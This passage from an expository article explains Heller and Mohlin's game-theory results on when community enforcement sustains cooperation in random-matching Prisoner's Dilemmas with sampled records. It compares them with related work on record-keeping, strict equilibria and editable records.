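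The value of q depends on how the committed players behave, but for this game it is always between 1/8 and 3/8. If they defected 10% of the time instead of 50%, for example, q would be about 14%. The incentives would also be weaker. The gains from defecting after seeing zero, one and two defections would be 1, 1.13 and 1.2, and the later loss would be 1.13.

### What "essentially unique" leaves open

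The theorem fixes the average response to a single defection, but not how each player responds. In the example, one sixth of the normal players always punish a single defection and the others never do. The same average would result if every normal player punished with probability 1/6.

Heller and Mohlin show that the choice between these two arrangements depends on rare encounters in which both players see exactly one defection. In the example, the partner then defects with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 5/18, compared with 1/6 for a partner who sees a clean sample. Someone who punishes more often has more defections on record and so has more of these encounters. Because defecting is more profitable against a likely defector, a player who already punishes often gains from punishing even more often. Players therefore do better by always punishing or never punishing than by randomising.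 The opposite can happen if committed players are less likely to defect after seeing a defection, in which case all normal players randomise.

The shares of the two types also tend to return to equilibrium. If fewer than one sixth of the normal players punish a single defection, defecting leads to smaller losses later, so the punishers earn more than the others and their share grows. If more than one sixth punish, their share shrinks. According to Heller and Mohlin, any smooth process in which the more successful strategy spreads leads to the equilibrium share if the initial share is between 0 and 1/k.

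A similar pattern works when the number of observed actions varies between encounters, as long as players usually see at least two. One defection in a short sample is then a worse sign about a partner than one in a long sample. Normal players who see one defection defect if the sample is shorter than some cutoff and cooperate if it is longer, and both responses occur at the cutoff.

### When players see only one action

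With k = 1, players can't distinguish an occasional defector from a habitual one because either may show a defection, so the response to a defection has to deter both. A player who always defects meets cooperation in a fraction 1 − q of rounds and earns (1 + g)(1 − q). This payoff must not exceed 1, so q must be at least g/(1 + g).

The normal players can't raise q to that level, because punishing must still be in their interest. In the example with g = 1, l = 3, and committed players who defect half the time, the two actions are equally good after an observed defection only if q = 0.4. Permanent defection then earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and cooperation fails. If g is 0.4 instead, q is about 0.32 and permanent defection earns about 0.95, so cooperation can hold.

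Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation in defensive games with k = 1 is possible only if g ≤ β. If there is only one kind of committed player, β is the probability that such a player defects after seeing a cooperation. With several kinds, it is an average that gives more weight to those who defect more often. Frequent defection by committed players helps sustain cooperation because it makes an observed defection a stronger warning, so normal players are willing to punish more often. Because β is always below 1, cooperation requires both g < 1 and suitable committed players. Neither restriction applies when k is at least 2, since everyone defects against a partner who shows two defections.

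### When g equals l

In the borderline case, the same cooperative pattern works, but so do others. Let g = l = 1 and k = 2. Defecting always gains 1, so any rule works if it makes each defection reduce the defector's later payoffs by exactly 1. One such rule, leaving aside a small correction for committed players, is to defect with probability 1/4 after one observed defection and 1/2 after two. Against a population that follows this rule, every strategy earns 1, including permanent defection. The uniqueness proof fails because it requires the gain from defecting to be strictly larger after two observed defections than after one.

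### How much disturbance the pattern withstands

The definition of a perfect equilibrium requires only that some choice of committed players supports it, so the equilibrium might depend on a convenient choice. Heller and Mohlin prove that in defensive games with k of at least 2, full cooperation is strictly perfect, meaning that it is an equilibrium outcome whatever the committed strategies are, as long as one of them produces every observation. This is false for k = 1 because of the condition on β.

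The pattern is also evolutionarily stable once a few committed players are present, so a small group that switches strategy together earns less than the rest. Extra punishers, for example, earn less against each other than the other players earn against them.

The remaining property is robustness to disturbances in the records. If something makes normal players look slightly worse than they are, their partners will punish them, but the punishment does not cascade because each defection provokes fewer than one further defection. In the example with 1% committed players, if normal players appear to defect in no more than about 1.5% of rounds, their response keeps the rate below that level. Heller and Mohlin add that their results extend to small errors in what players observe or do. Observation errors can be much more common than committed players, as long as there are some committed players.

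These results concern a committed share that goes to zero while k stays fixed, and for larger samples the share may have to be very small. Suppose players see ten actions and 1% of the population defects at random half of the time. Nearly every sample from a committed player then contains at least two defections, so normal players defect in about 1% of rounds just from punishing committed players. At that rate, about 0.4% of normal players' samples also contain two or more defections, which leads to more punishment and still worse records. Even if nobody punished a sample with only one defection, defection would settle at a low rate only if the committed share was below about 0.6%. With samples of two actions, a share of 1% causes no such problem.

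### Universal defection remains an equilibrium

The second theorem describes how normal players must behave if they cooperate fully, but universal defection is also a perfect equilibrium for every Prisoner's Dilemma and every k.

With g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, a player who cooperates in a share a of rounds in such a population loses at least a. Only committed players could reward this. They are a share ε of partners, each sees a cooperative action with probability at most 2a, and their cooperation is worth at most 4. The reward is therefore at most 8εa, which is less than a if fewer than 12.5% of the players are committed. Permanent defection is then the only best reply.

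The stronger requirements don't rule out the universal defection equilibrium either, because it is strictly perfect, evolutionarily stable and robust, just as full cooperation is. The theorem also doesn't show that partial cooperation in defensive games must follow the same pattern, because its proof assumes that normal players almost always cooperate.

The model alone does not determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Heller and Mohlin sketch one addition that could, in which players can give up a small amount of payoff to send a signal before the game, and the same amount to check whether their partner has sent it. In a population of defectors, a small group could use the signal to recognise each other and cooperate only with each other. They would earn more than the defectors and spread.

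In a defensive game, the next successful group would stop paying to check for the signal and rely on records instead, using the pattern described above. A later group would also stop sending the signal. The population would then be at the cooperative equilibrium, which newcomers with signals could no longer disturb. In an offensive game, players who send the signal and then defect would exploit the cooperators and take over, and players who defect without signaling would then replace them. The population would alternate between cooperation and defection. The argument for cooperation in defensive games assumes costs within a particular range and newcomers of the right kind, and Heller and Mohlin don't give a full proof.

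Few experiments bear on the difference between offensive and defensive games. Heller and Mohlin cite several experiments with changing partners in which g = l, or in which only one player in each pair decides whether to help. When people saw three to six of their partner's past actions, they typically cooperated 50% to 75% of the time. The only experiment they know of in which g and l differ is Gong and Yang's, which used an offensive game with g = 0.8 and l = 0.4. People cooperated only 30% to 50% of the time in that game, although they saw ten past actions and had more information about each one.

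The difference is in the predicted direction, but it comes from separate experiments, and none of them used a defensive game. A cooperation rate of 30% to 50% is far from the universal defection that the first theorem predicts. In these experiments, people were more likely to defect against partners with more defections on record, which fits the cooperative pattern but also fits many other rules for punishing bad records.

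## What remains of that uniqueness when strategies are unrestricted

In the stationary model, players can react only to the number of defections they see. In an appendix, Heller and Mohlin drop this restriction and restore the usual features of a repeated game. Their results on when full cooperation is possible change very little, but they can no longer prove that players must cooperate in one particular way, and mostly offer conjectures instead.

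### A game with a first round

The population is still infinite and players still meet in random pairs, but play now begins in round 0 and players discount later payoffs by δ. Before each round, a player sees the partner's last k actions in order, or all of them if there are fewer than k. A strategy may depend on the date and on everything the player has seen and done since round 0. With k = 2, a player can have 8 private histories in round 1 and 128 in round 2, whereas a stationary strategy distinguishes only three samples.

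In the stationary model, the same strategies could be consistent with both general cooperation and general defection. The first round removes this ambiguity because everyone starts with an empty record, so the strategies determine all later play.

The committed players remain, and perfect equilibrium is defined as before. At least one committed strategy must now give each action at least some fixed positive probability after every history. Full cooperation means that normal players' average payoff approaches 1.

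Heller and Mohlin let players see a partner's most recent actions because this differs as much as possible from the stationary model, in which the sample comes from the partner's entire past. They say their results also hold if players see k actions drawn at random from the last n.

### Where full cooperation is possible

Heller and Mohlin's Theorem 6 has two parts:

- If g > l, full cooperation is not a perfect equilibrium outcome.
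- If g ≤ l, k ≥ 2 and δ > l/(l+1), it is.

For l = 3, the condition on patience is δ > 0.75.

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose that normal players almost always cooperate in the offensive example, where g = 2.3 and l = 1.7. Nearly every partner then has a clean record and is about to cooperate, so defecting gains almost exactly 2.3. Normal players will cooperate only if a defection lowers their later payoffs by at least that much.

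Suppose a player meets someone whose last k actions were all defections. This partner may well be committed and may defect again. If the chance that the partner defects again is 20%, the player gains 2.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 2.18 by defecting. The later loss is still at least 2.3, so the player cooperates. But then partners almost always cooperate with someone who defects from round 0 onwards. That person earns close to 3.3 a round, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

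For the second part, Heller and Mohlin construct an equilibrium. With k = 2, normal players follow this rule:

- A player who defected in the last round cooperates, whatever the partner's record.
- Any other player defects if both of the partner's last two actions were defections, and defects with probability qₜ in round t if only the last one was.
- In all remaining cases, the player cooperates.

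The construction also needs suitable committed players, who are more likely to defect if they have just defected. For example, let them defect with probability 50% after a round in which they defected and 5% otherwise, and let g = 1, l = 3 and δ = 0.9. The probability qₜ is 83% in round 1, falls to 56% in round 2, and settles at about 37%. A normal player who cooperated in the last round then faces these incentives:

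| Partner's last two actions, older first | Chance that the partner defects | Gain from defecting now | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | about 0 | 1 | 1.32 |
| D, C | 2% | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| C, D | 16% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| D, D | 50% | 2 | 1.32 |

The later loss comes entirely from the next partner, who defects with probability 37% instead of cooperating. This lowers the player's expected payoff by 4 × 0.37, discounted by one round. The gain equals the loss only when the partner's single defection is recent, so players are willing to randomise only then. In Takahashi's belief-free equilibria, by contrast, players are indifferent after every history.

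A player who has just defected would lose much more by defecting again, because the next partner would see two defections and be certain to defect. The loss is 3.6, while the gain is at most 2. Someone who always defects gets 2 in round 0, a little in round 1 and almost nothing afterwards, or about 0.23 a round.

The example also shows where the condition on δ comes from. A player can gain up to l by defecting, and the next partner can lower that player's payoff by at most δ(l+1). If δ(l+1) > l, a punishment probability below 1 is always enough to offset the gain. Each defection by a normal player then leads to fewer than one further defection on average, so defections do not spread. With 1% committed players, normal players in the example defect in about one in a thousand rounds.

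Theorem 6 doesn't show that cooperation fails when δ is below l/(l+1). It requires only that no player can gain by switching strategy at the start of the game. If players must also respond optimally after histories that the equilibrium never produces, Heller and Mohlin need the stronger condition δᵏ⁻¹ > l/(l+1). With l = 3 and k = 5, this raises the required discount factor from 0.75 to about 0.93. Heller and Mohlin also say that when players see only one action in a defensive game, cooperation is possible only if g is below a threshold that depends on δ and approaches 1 as players become more patient.

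### When a bad record no longer predicts defection

In offensive games, the stationary model ruled out any cooperation by normal players, while Theorem 6 rules out only full cooperation. An equilibrium in which normal players cooperate 90% of the time would not contradict the theorem.

The earlier proof relied on the inference that a partner who has defected more often is more likely to defect now. This can fail when players react to their own past actions. In the equilibrium above, for example, normal players who have just defected cooperate for a while to repair the damage, so a recent defection by a normal player predicts cooperation.

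In an offensive game, this could restore the incentive to punish. Suppose that partners with a recent defection defect 10% of the time and partners with a clean record defect 40% of the time. With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, defecting gains 2.24 against a partner with a recent defection and 2.06 against one with a clean record. If the later loss from defecting is 2.15, players want to defect against the former and cooperate with the latter.

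Heller and Mohlin conjecture that an equilibrium of this kind exists, but they don't construct one. In it, normal players would sometimes cooperate, and would be more likely to do so if they had recently defected more often themselves or if their partner had recently cooperated more often. The rates of 10% and 40% are assumptions, and in an equilibrium they would have to result from the players' strategies.

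The same idea cannot produce full cooperation. If nearly everyone cooperates, a partner with a clean record is almost certain to cooperate, so no other record can be a better sign of cooperation. Defecting against clean partners is then the most profitable kind of defection.

### Committed players who reverse the incentive to punish

In the stationary model, players who saw at least two actions could cooperate fully in defensive games whatever the committed strategies were. When strategies are unrestricted, Theorem 6 shows only that full cooperation is possible for some choice of committed players. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that other choices rule it out.

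In their example, committed players usually defect if they have defected at most once in the last k rounds, and usually cooperate otherwise. If k = 2 and they defect with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, they mostly repeat a cycle of two defections and one cooperation, so their last two actions are both defections about a third of the time.

With g = 1 and l = 3, defecting against a committed player gains

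1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 after at most one recent defection, and

1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 after two.

A partner with two defections on record is now more likely to cooperate than a partner with one, so players have less reason to punish the partner with two.

Suppose normal players try to sustain full cooperation by punishing a partner who defected in the last round but not in the round before. At δ = 0.9, they are willing to randomise between cooperating and defecting against such a partner if they defect with probability 52%. About half of the partners with this record are then committed, so the gain from defecting, about 1.87, equals the later loss.

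A partner who has defected twice in a row is almost certainly committed and will probably cooperate. A normal player would gain only 1.2 by defecting and would lose 1.87 later, so normal players cooperate.

A player who always defects can exploit this. After two rounds, every partner sees two defections and mistakes the player for a committed one who is about to cooperate. Normal partners therefore cooperate, and the player gets 2 in nearly every round. Including the first two rounds, the player's payoff is about 1.9 a round, compared with 1 for someone who always cooperates. Normal players would therefore copy the permanent defector, so cooperation would collapse.

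This calculation rules out one way of sustaining cooperation against these committed players. A proof of the conjecture would also have to rule out all the others, including strategies that depend on the date or on a longer private history. The problem does not arise in the stationary model, because its committed players cannot react to their own past.

### Could another pattern sustain full cooperation?

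A variant of the stationary pattern still works in defensive games, but Heller and Mohlin cannot show that it is the only pattern that does. They have no counterexample either, so uniqueness in this larger set of strategies remains an open question.

The original proof needed two defections to be a worse sign than one, and the later loss to be the same in both cases. Neither condition is guaranteed when strategies are unrestricted. The partner may be less likely to defect after two defections than after one, as in the example above, and the later loss can vary with the date and with what the player did in recent rounds.

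The equilibrium behind Theorem 6 does not strictly follow the pattern, because a player who has just defected cooperates even with a partner who shows two defections. But normal players rarely defect, and they rarely meet a committed partner in the round after a defection, so this hardly affects average behaviour.

Heller and Mohlin conjecture that in any equilibrium with full cooperation, normal players always cooperate after seeing no defections, usually defect with an average probability below 1/k after seeing one (though not necessarily in every round), and defect with a relatively high average probability after seeing many.

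Their own equilibrium is consistent with the condition on single defections. With k = 2, two successive partners see an isolated defection by a normal player. The first defects with probability 37% and the second cooperates, so their average probability of defecting is about 18%, well below 1/2.

A rule that depends on the date could depart further from the pattern. For instance, suppose every tenth round is an amnesty, in which normal players cooperate with everyone. In the next round, they defect against anyone who defected during the amnesty and otherwise act as if it had not happened. In all other rounds, they follow a rule like the one above. Let k be 3, so that just after an amnesty players can still see the two ordinary rounds before it, and keep the same payoffs, discount factor and committed players as in the table.

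The rule passes some simple tests. During the amnesty, a player who defects against a partner who has just defected gains 2, because such a partner is probably committed and defects half of the time. But the player loses about 3.6 in the next round, when a normal partner is certain to defect. Normal players are willing to carry out this punishment because only committed players defect during an amnesty, and a normal player who punishes a committed one gains 2 and later loses about 1.3. A player who always defects benefits from every amnesty but earns only about 0.35 a round.

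The amnesties must be rare. If every second round were an amnesty, a permanent defector would get 2 in half the rounds and average slightly more than 1 after discounting, so the rule would fail.

These tests do not establish an equilibrium. To refute uniqueness, one would have to check that

- the rule is optimal after each of the eight possible three-action records, given how likely a partner with that record is to defect;
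- it is also optimal for players with defections on their own records, such as someone who punished a partner just before an amnesty;
- no plan involving several defections is profitable; and
- normal players' defections become negligible as the committed share goes to zero.

If the rule passed, there would be a fully cooperative equilibrium in which normal players regularly ignore two or more defections, so the stationary pattern would not be the only one in the unrestricted game. Heller and Mohlin's conjecture could still be true, since normal players would punish repeated defectors in about nine rounds out of ten. A counterexample would need a larger departure, such as an equilibrium in which players usually cooperate with partners who have defected many times.

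### Later work

A brief search found no proof or counterexample for any of these conjectures. Several later papers study similar questions in other models.

The closest work is *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021). Players enter and leave an infinite population, and each carries a record that partners can see. Strategies may depend on both players' records, so players can react to their own past. But the model has no first round and no common date.

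They ask when cooperation is possible if a record depends only on its owner's actions. They require equilibria to be strict, meaning that each player's prescribed action is strictly better than the alternative, and that partners never settle on one equilibrium of their encounter when another is available that both would prefer. In defensive games, full cooperation is then possible if l is sufficiently larger than g, or if g is small enough. In all other cases, including every offensive game, everyone always defects.

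This suggests that letting players react to their own records is not enough to produce partial cooperation in offensive games. But it doesn't refute Heller and Mohlin's conjecture, because partial cooperation may require players to be indifferent between the two actions, which strict equilibria rule out.

In some of these equilibria, certain players cooperate even with a partner who is about to defect. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky call these players' records "supercooperator" records and explain that they prevent too many players from ending up with records at which they always defect. In Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium, players who have just defected similarly cooperate with everyone to avoid a second defection.

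*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) describes a different pattern, in which two partners cooperate if both have good records and defect otherwise. A player's record counts their defections and is good while the count is below a threshold K. A player with a bad record therefore defects against everyone, whereas in Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium a player who has just defected cooperates with everyone.

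If K is greater than 2, players also cooperate with partners who have defected twice. They need this tolerance because records contain errors, and with a low threshold almost all long-lived players would eventually have bad records. But not every K works, because a player one defection away from a bad record must still be willing to defect against a bad partner rather than cooperate to protect their own record.

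Clark and colleagues' 2019 paper has a uniqueness result for a tolerant version of grim trigger, which applies if players can add fake interactions to their records and can coordinate with their current partner. Which strategy is singled out therefore depends on the model's assumptions. Neither paper provides a counterexample to Heller and Mohlin's conjecture, because the disturbances in these models come from errors in the records rather than from committed players.

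*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds some cooperation in offensive games when players can erase signals from their own records. This model too differs from Heller and Mohlin's, in which players cannot alter their records, so the result does not confirm their conjecture about offensive games.

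## How the result depends on what players learn about their partners

The records considered so far show only the partner's own actions, so a player who sees a defection cannot tell whether the partner cheated a cooperator or punished a defector. Heller and Mohlin also study three kinds of record that include some information about how the partner's past opponents behaved. With each kind, the games that allow full cooperation are no longer exactly the defensive ones.

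### Mild and acute games

A player who defects against a cooperator gains g. What deters this is that later partners may see the defection and defect in response, each of them costing the player l + 1. If r is the average number of later partners who respond in this way, deterrence requires

r ≥ g/(l + 1).

In the earlier notation, r is kq. The right-hand side is always below 1 because g is less than 1 + l. Heller and Mohlin call a game mild if the right-hand side is below 1/2, which means g < (l + 1)/2, and acute if it is above 1/2. In a helping game with g = l, a player gives up g so that the partner gains 1 + g. This game is mild when the partner gains more than twice what the player gives up.

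The defensive example with g = 1 and l = 3 is mild, since its minimum r is 0.25. The offensive example with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7 is acute, since its minimum r is 0.85. A game can also be mild and offensive (g = 0.6, l = 0.4) or acute and defensive (g = 2.5, l = 3).

### Records of conflicts

Suppose players learn only whether each of the partner's k sampled rounds ended in mutual cooperation. Any other outcome counts as a conflict. Heller and Mohlin have in mind disputes in which each side blames the other and finding out who cheated would be too costly for outsiders.

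They prove (Theorem 3) that if players see at least two rounds, full cooperation is a perfect equilibrium outcome in mild games but not in acute ones. In mild games, full cooperation also requires normal players to follow the same pattern as in the stationary model, but in response to conflicts instead of defections. They cooperate after seeing no conflicts, defect after seeing two or more, and respond to one with a mix of cooperation and defection.

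Whether the game is offensive no longer matters. If the partner is going to defect, the round will be recorded as a conflict whatever the player does, so defecting causes no later loss. Against a partner who defects with probability p, the gain from defecting is (1 − p)g + pl, and the later loss is (1 − p)r(l + 1). In the mild offensive game with g = 0.6 and l = 0.4, suppose r is 0.45. Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, the gain from defecting is 0.60 and the later loss is 0.63. At p = 7%, both are about 0.59. At p = 20%, the gain is 0.56 and the loss is about 0.50. Players therefore want to defect against the partners who look most likely to defect, even though the immediate gain is smaller with them.

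The problem in acute games is that punishment spreads. When one player defects against a cooperator, the conflict appears on both records, and later partners punish the victim as often as the culprit. Each defection therefore provokes 2r further defections. The chain dies out only if r is below 1/2, but in an acute game an r that small doesn't deter anyone. With g = 2.5 and l = 3, r must be at least 0.625, so each defection leads to at least 1.25 more. After ten steps, a single defection has grown to about nine, and no steady state has a defection rate that is positive but close to zero.

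Players can sustain cooperation in the same game if they see actions instead of conflicts. Then only the defector's record gets worse, so the chain dies out whenever r is below 1.

### Records of both players' actions

When players see what both sides did in each sampled round, full cooperation is again possible in mild games and impossible in acute ones (Theorem 4). This holds even though players can now distinguish someone who defected from someone whose partner defected.

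In the equilibrium that Heller and Mohlin construct for mild games, normal players defect if at least two of the sampled rounds lacked mutual cooperation. If only one did, some normal players defect when the partner was the only defector in that round, but all of them cooperate when both sides defected or only the partner cooperated.

Whether it makes sense to forgive a mutual defection depends on which players are usually involved in one. Suppose that committed players defect rarely. Each of their lone defections provokes, on average, r lone defections by normal players, these provoke r² more, and so on, for a total of r/(1 − r). A lone defector is therefore committed with probability 1 − r. Mutual defection typically happens when a normal player punishes a committed one, so a player with one mutual defection on record is committed with probability 1/2. A lone defection is thus stronger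 evidence that a player is committed if r is below 1/2, as it can be in a mild game. In an acute game, r is above 1/2, so mutual defection is the stronger evidence.

Normal players in an acute game would therefore always defect after seeing a mutual defection, so punishing a defector lowers a player's later payoffs. With k = 2 and l = 3, a player who defects against a defector will on average meet two later partners who see the mutual defection and defect in response, for a loss of 8. If the player cooperates instead, the record shows them as the victim, and later partners who see it defect with probability w, for a loss of 8w. If w is below 1/2, the loss from punishing is over 4 greater than the loss from cooperating, and punishing gains at most 3, so nobody punishes. If w is 1/2 or more, each lone defection leads to at least one further defection against the victim, as well as those against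 the culprit, and defections spread as they do with records of conflicts.

Seeing both actions also makes it less clear what will happen to someone who deviates. Heller and Mohlin give an example in which players see three rounds and defect if at least two were mutual defections. Everyone may defect against someone who always defects, because the record is then full of mutual defections. But they might equally well go on cooperating, because the record is then full of lone defections, which don't lead partners to defect. Or they might defect half of the time.

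### Hiding what a player did to a defector

The third record shows the partner's action only in rounds where the partner's opponent cooperated. In other rounds, it shows only that the opponent defected. With this record, full cooperation is a perfect equilibrium outcome in every Prisoner's Dilemma if players see at least two rounds (Theorem 5).

Later partners now can't tell whether a player who faced a defector cooperated or defected, so they have no reason to treat the two cases differently. This lets players punish likely defectors without being punished for it later. When only one player defects, this still counts against that player but no longer against the victim, so r only has to be below 1, and the minimum of g/(l + 1) always is. In the offensive example, this minimum is 0.85, so each defection leads to nearly six others before the chain dies out.

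This record partly serves the same purpose as the good and bad labels in Sugden's and Kandori's models, but nobody has to trace who deserved what. It differs from those labels in that a player who defects against someone with a bad reputation gets a mark if that person happens to cooperate.

The table shows which games allow full cooperation when players see at least two rounds.

| Game | Example | Partner's actions | Conflicts | Both players' actions | Actions against cooperators |
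|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, defensive | g = 1, l = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild, offensive | g = 0.6, l = 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acute, defensive | g = 2.5, l = 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Acute, offensive | g = 2.3, l = 1.7 | No | No | No | Yes |

Giving players more information can prevent cooperation. A record of both players' actions contains everything in the other three records, but it does not support cooperation in acute games, where hiding part of it would make cooperation possible. Players would do better if they all ignored the extra detail, but each gains by using it.

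The results in the last two columns also depend on how the committed players behave. If they defect most of the time, normal players always defect against them, so committed players are rarely lone defectors. A partner whose record shows a lone defection is then probably normal, so the record gives little reason to suspect a committed player, and cooperation fails. Theorems 4 and 5 therefore require committed players of a suitable kind.

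The uniqueness claim is also weaker for these records. Theorem 3 includes it, but Theorems 4 and 5 state only that cooperation is possible. Heller and Mohlin nevertheless describe the supporting behaviour as essentially the same in all cases. They also say that the conditions in the table carry over to unrestricted strategies, but in their appendix they work this out only for records of actions and call the other cases analogous.

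### Strict equilibria in place of stationary strategies

Heller and Mohlin get their uniqueness result by limiting the strategies that players may use. Clark and colleagues instead allow more strategies but impose stricter requirements on an equilibrium. In their 2021 model, newcomers with empty records replace the players who leave. A record can list all of a player's past actions, but each action has a small chance of being recorded incorrectly. Their results on when cooperation is possible apply in the limit as players' lifetimes become long and recording errors become rare.

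The equilibria must be strict, meaning that one action is better than the other for every pair of records. This makes it unnecessary to assume, as part of stationarity, that players ignore the rest of their private history. In a steady state, only the two partners' current records affect the payoff from each action. If a strategy prescribed different actions in two situations with the same records, each action would have the same payoff in both situations, so the two actions could not both be strictly best.

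The replacement is incomplete, however. Players can still react to their own record, which a stationary strategy does not allow. The model also considers only steady states, so strategies cannot depend on the date, and it cannot include a rule like the amnesty in every tenth round described earlier. Strictness also excludes Heller and Mohlin's own pattern, which requires cooperation and defection to be equally good after one observed defection.

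The other requirement, coordination-proofness, is that partners never settle on one equilibrium of their encounter when both would prefer another. Each player's payoff in the encounter includes the effect of their action on their own record.

Suppose that g = 0.5 and l = 2, and that one more recorded defection would reduce a player's later payoffs by 1. Counting that reduction, the player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (1 rather than 0.5) and to defect against a defector (−1 rather than −2). If two such players meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and coordination-proofness selects cooperation. Clark and colleagues call these players preciprocators, because they reciprocate what they expect the partner to do. If a recorded defection reduced later payoffs by only 0.3, the player would defect against everyone. If the reduction were 3, the player would be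 a supercooperator, who cooperates even with a defector.

Preciprocators exist only if the future payoff a player loses from a recorded defection can be greater than g but less than l, so the game must be defensive (g < l). When g is at least l, every player in a strict equilibrium either defects against everyone or cooperates with everyone. A player's record then has no effect on how others behave, so players have no reason to avoid recorded defections, and they all always defect. This holds for any record that depends only on its owner's actions.

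In defensive games, Clark and colleagues find that full cooperation is possible if

g < 1 or l > g + g².

Otherwise the only strict, coordination-proof equilibrium is permanent defection. (They use "mild" for games with g below 1, unlike Heller and Mohlin.) The example with g = 1 and l = 3 meets the condition because l exceeds 2. The acute defensive game with g = 2.5 and l = 3 does not, because l would have to exceed 8.75, although Heller and Mohlin's pattern sustains full cooperation there.

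Two inequalities produce this condition. Let P be the share of preciprocators and S the share of supercooperators. Someone who always defects earns 1 + g from each supercooperator and 0 from everyone else. This must be less than 1, or newcomers would defect all their lives, so S < 1/(1 + g). The other inequality is

P + S(l − g) > g.

In the simplest case, the left-hand side is the largest loss that one more recorded defection can cause a preciprocator with the best possible record. Such a player currently earns P + S a round, but gets a defection on record after each encounter with a defector. The losses from these defections must account for the whole gap between P + S and the average payoff over a lifetime, and this gap is limited.

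Without supercooperators, the left-hand side is P, which cannot exceed 1, so cooperation fails whenever g is 1 or more. With g = 1 and l = 3, shares of 70% preciprocators and 25% supercooperators satisfy both inequalities, since 0.7 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.2.

In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct for these games, players become supercooperators by accumulating defections. Newcomers start by defecting against everyone. After a certain number of recorded defections they become preciprocators, and after some more they become supercooperators. One further defection makes them permanent defectors. Because players may leave the population before reaching this last stage, the threat of it is strongest for supercooperators, who are willing to lose l rather than defect once more. Their restraint keeps down the number of permanent defectors, so preciprocators have fewer defectors to punish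 and their own records deteriorate more slowly.

Errors are essential to the negative result. If records were perfect, grim trigger could sustain full cooperation in some of the excluded games, because nobody would have a defection on record. Errors therefore play a role in this model similar to that of committed players in Heller and Mohlin's.

### When the record includes the other side

Clark and colleagues also consider records that include what past partners did to the record's owner. They compare the two kinds of record to online ratings. On eBay, users see a trader's ratings but not how the trader's past partners treated others, while Airbnb users can look up the feedback those partners received.

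With this additional information, strict and coordination-proof equilibria can support full cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Players use a version of grim trigger that treats any recorded outcome other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection as a violation. When a player in good standing meets one in bad standing, both defect, so the punishment is recorded as mutual defection and the punisher stays in good standing.

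This is nearly the opposite of Theorem 4, in which the same kind of information fails in acute games. In Heller and Mohlin's model, mutual defection is a warning sign in acute games because it usually involves a committed player. It is harmless in the grim-trigger equilibrium because everyone follows the rule and only recording errors disturb it. Players can also take their own standing into account, which stationary strategies do not allow. The effect of a record therefore depends on what disturbs the equilibrium and which strategies players may use.

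Players can also separate punishment from cheating by punishing with a different action. Clark and colleagues show that records of a player's own actions are usually enough to sustain cooperation if players can refuse to interact and refusal gives both of them less than mutual cooperation. Players gain nothing by refusing to deal with a cooperator, so refusal doesn't have to be penalised. The strict equilibria that sustain cooperation this way don't depend on whether g is larger than l.

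### Records that players can edit

In all these models, players cannot alter their records. Harry Pei removes this assumption in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2025). Each action produces a signal, and before meeting the next partner a player may erase any of the signals on their own record. One of his examples is restaurants that pay customers to withdraw bad reviews. Partners see the remaining signals, but not the player's age or how many signals were erased.

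Pei's main theorem is that players who live long enough almost never cooperate. A player can always erase the latest signal and keep the old record, so a player's prospects never get worse. Cooperation therefore has to be rewarded with better prospects, and these cannot improve forever. Suppose g = 1 and l = 3, and players discount each later round by 1% and live for 100,000 rounds on average. Each act of cooperation must raise the player's expected future payoff, which can never exceed 2 a round, by about 1% of the one-round gain from defecting, which is at least 1. Players can therefore cooperate in fewer than 200 rounds on average, or 0.2% of their lives.

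When players' lives are shorter, some cooperation is possible, and offensive games then have the advantage. The 2024 version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* explains why by comparing players with the best and the worst prospects. Those with the best prospects have nothing left to gain from a good record, so they always defect. In a defensive game, anyone willing to cooperate with them would be at least as willing to cooperate with everybody else. The best record therefore earns no more cooperation than the worst, so nobody has a reason to acquire it.

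In an offensive game, a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. Pei divides players into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other.

For example, suppose g = 2.3, l = 1.7, and players live for five rounds on average and discount each later round by 3%. In equilibrium, about 24% of players are juniors, and they cooperate with each other about 20% of the time. A senior earns about 0.78 a round. Becoming a senior is worth about 1.8 in later payoffs, slightly more than the 1.7 a junior loses by cooperating with one. If players lived for 100 rounds on average, only about 1% would be juniors, so seniors would have almost nobody to exploit and the arrangement would collapse.

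Even when it works, players cooperate in only about 19% of their rounds in this example. Pei shows that if players can edit their records, the cooperation rate in every equilibrium stays below a bound that is less than 100%. His results therefore concern partial cooperation and aren't an alternative to Heller and Mohlin's fully cooperative pattern. The reversal also depends on how players can edit their records. If they can add signals but not erase them, and signals are noisy, defensive games are again the ones that allow some cooperation.

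### Purifiability

The comparison between offensive and defensive games in Pei's model applies to purifiable equilibria, which survive when each player has a little private information about their own payoffs. This requirement matters when players randomise, because they do so only when both actions are equally good, and a small private change in payoffs would break the tie. The equilibrium is purifiable if such private differences can reproduce the randomness, with each player choosing their best action given their own payoffs.

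Takahashi's belief-free equilibria can break down if players have even slight private preferences between the actions. In the earlier example, players cooperate after seeing a cooperation and defect 85% of the time after seeing a defection, although the two actions are equally good for them in both cases. A player with a slight taste for cooperation would therefore always cooperate, and one with a slight taste for defection would always defect. Partners' behaviour would then no longer depend on a player's record, so nobody would have a reason to cooperate.

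Heller and Mohlin's pattern seems more likely to survive small private differences in payoffs. In their example with q = 1/6, cooperating is better by 1/3 after a sample with no defections, and defecting is better by 2/3 after two observed defections. Private payoff differences much smaller than these margins would change behaviour only after a single observed defection, where the pattern requires some players to defect and others to cooperate. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the pattern is purifiable.

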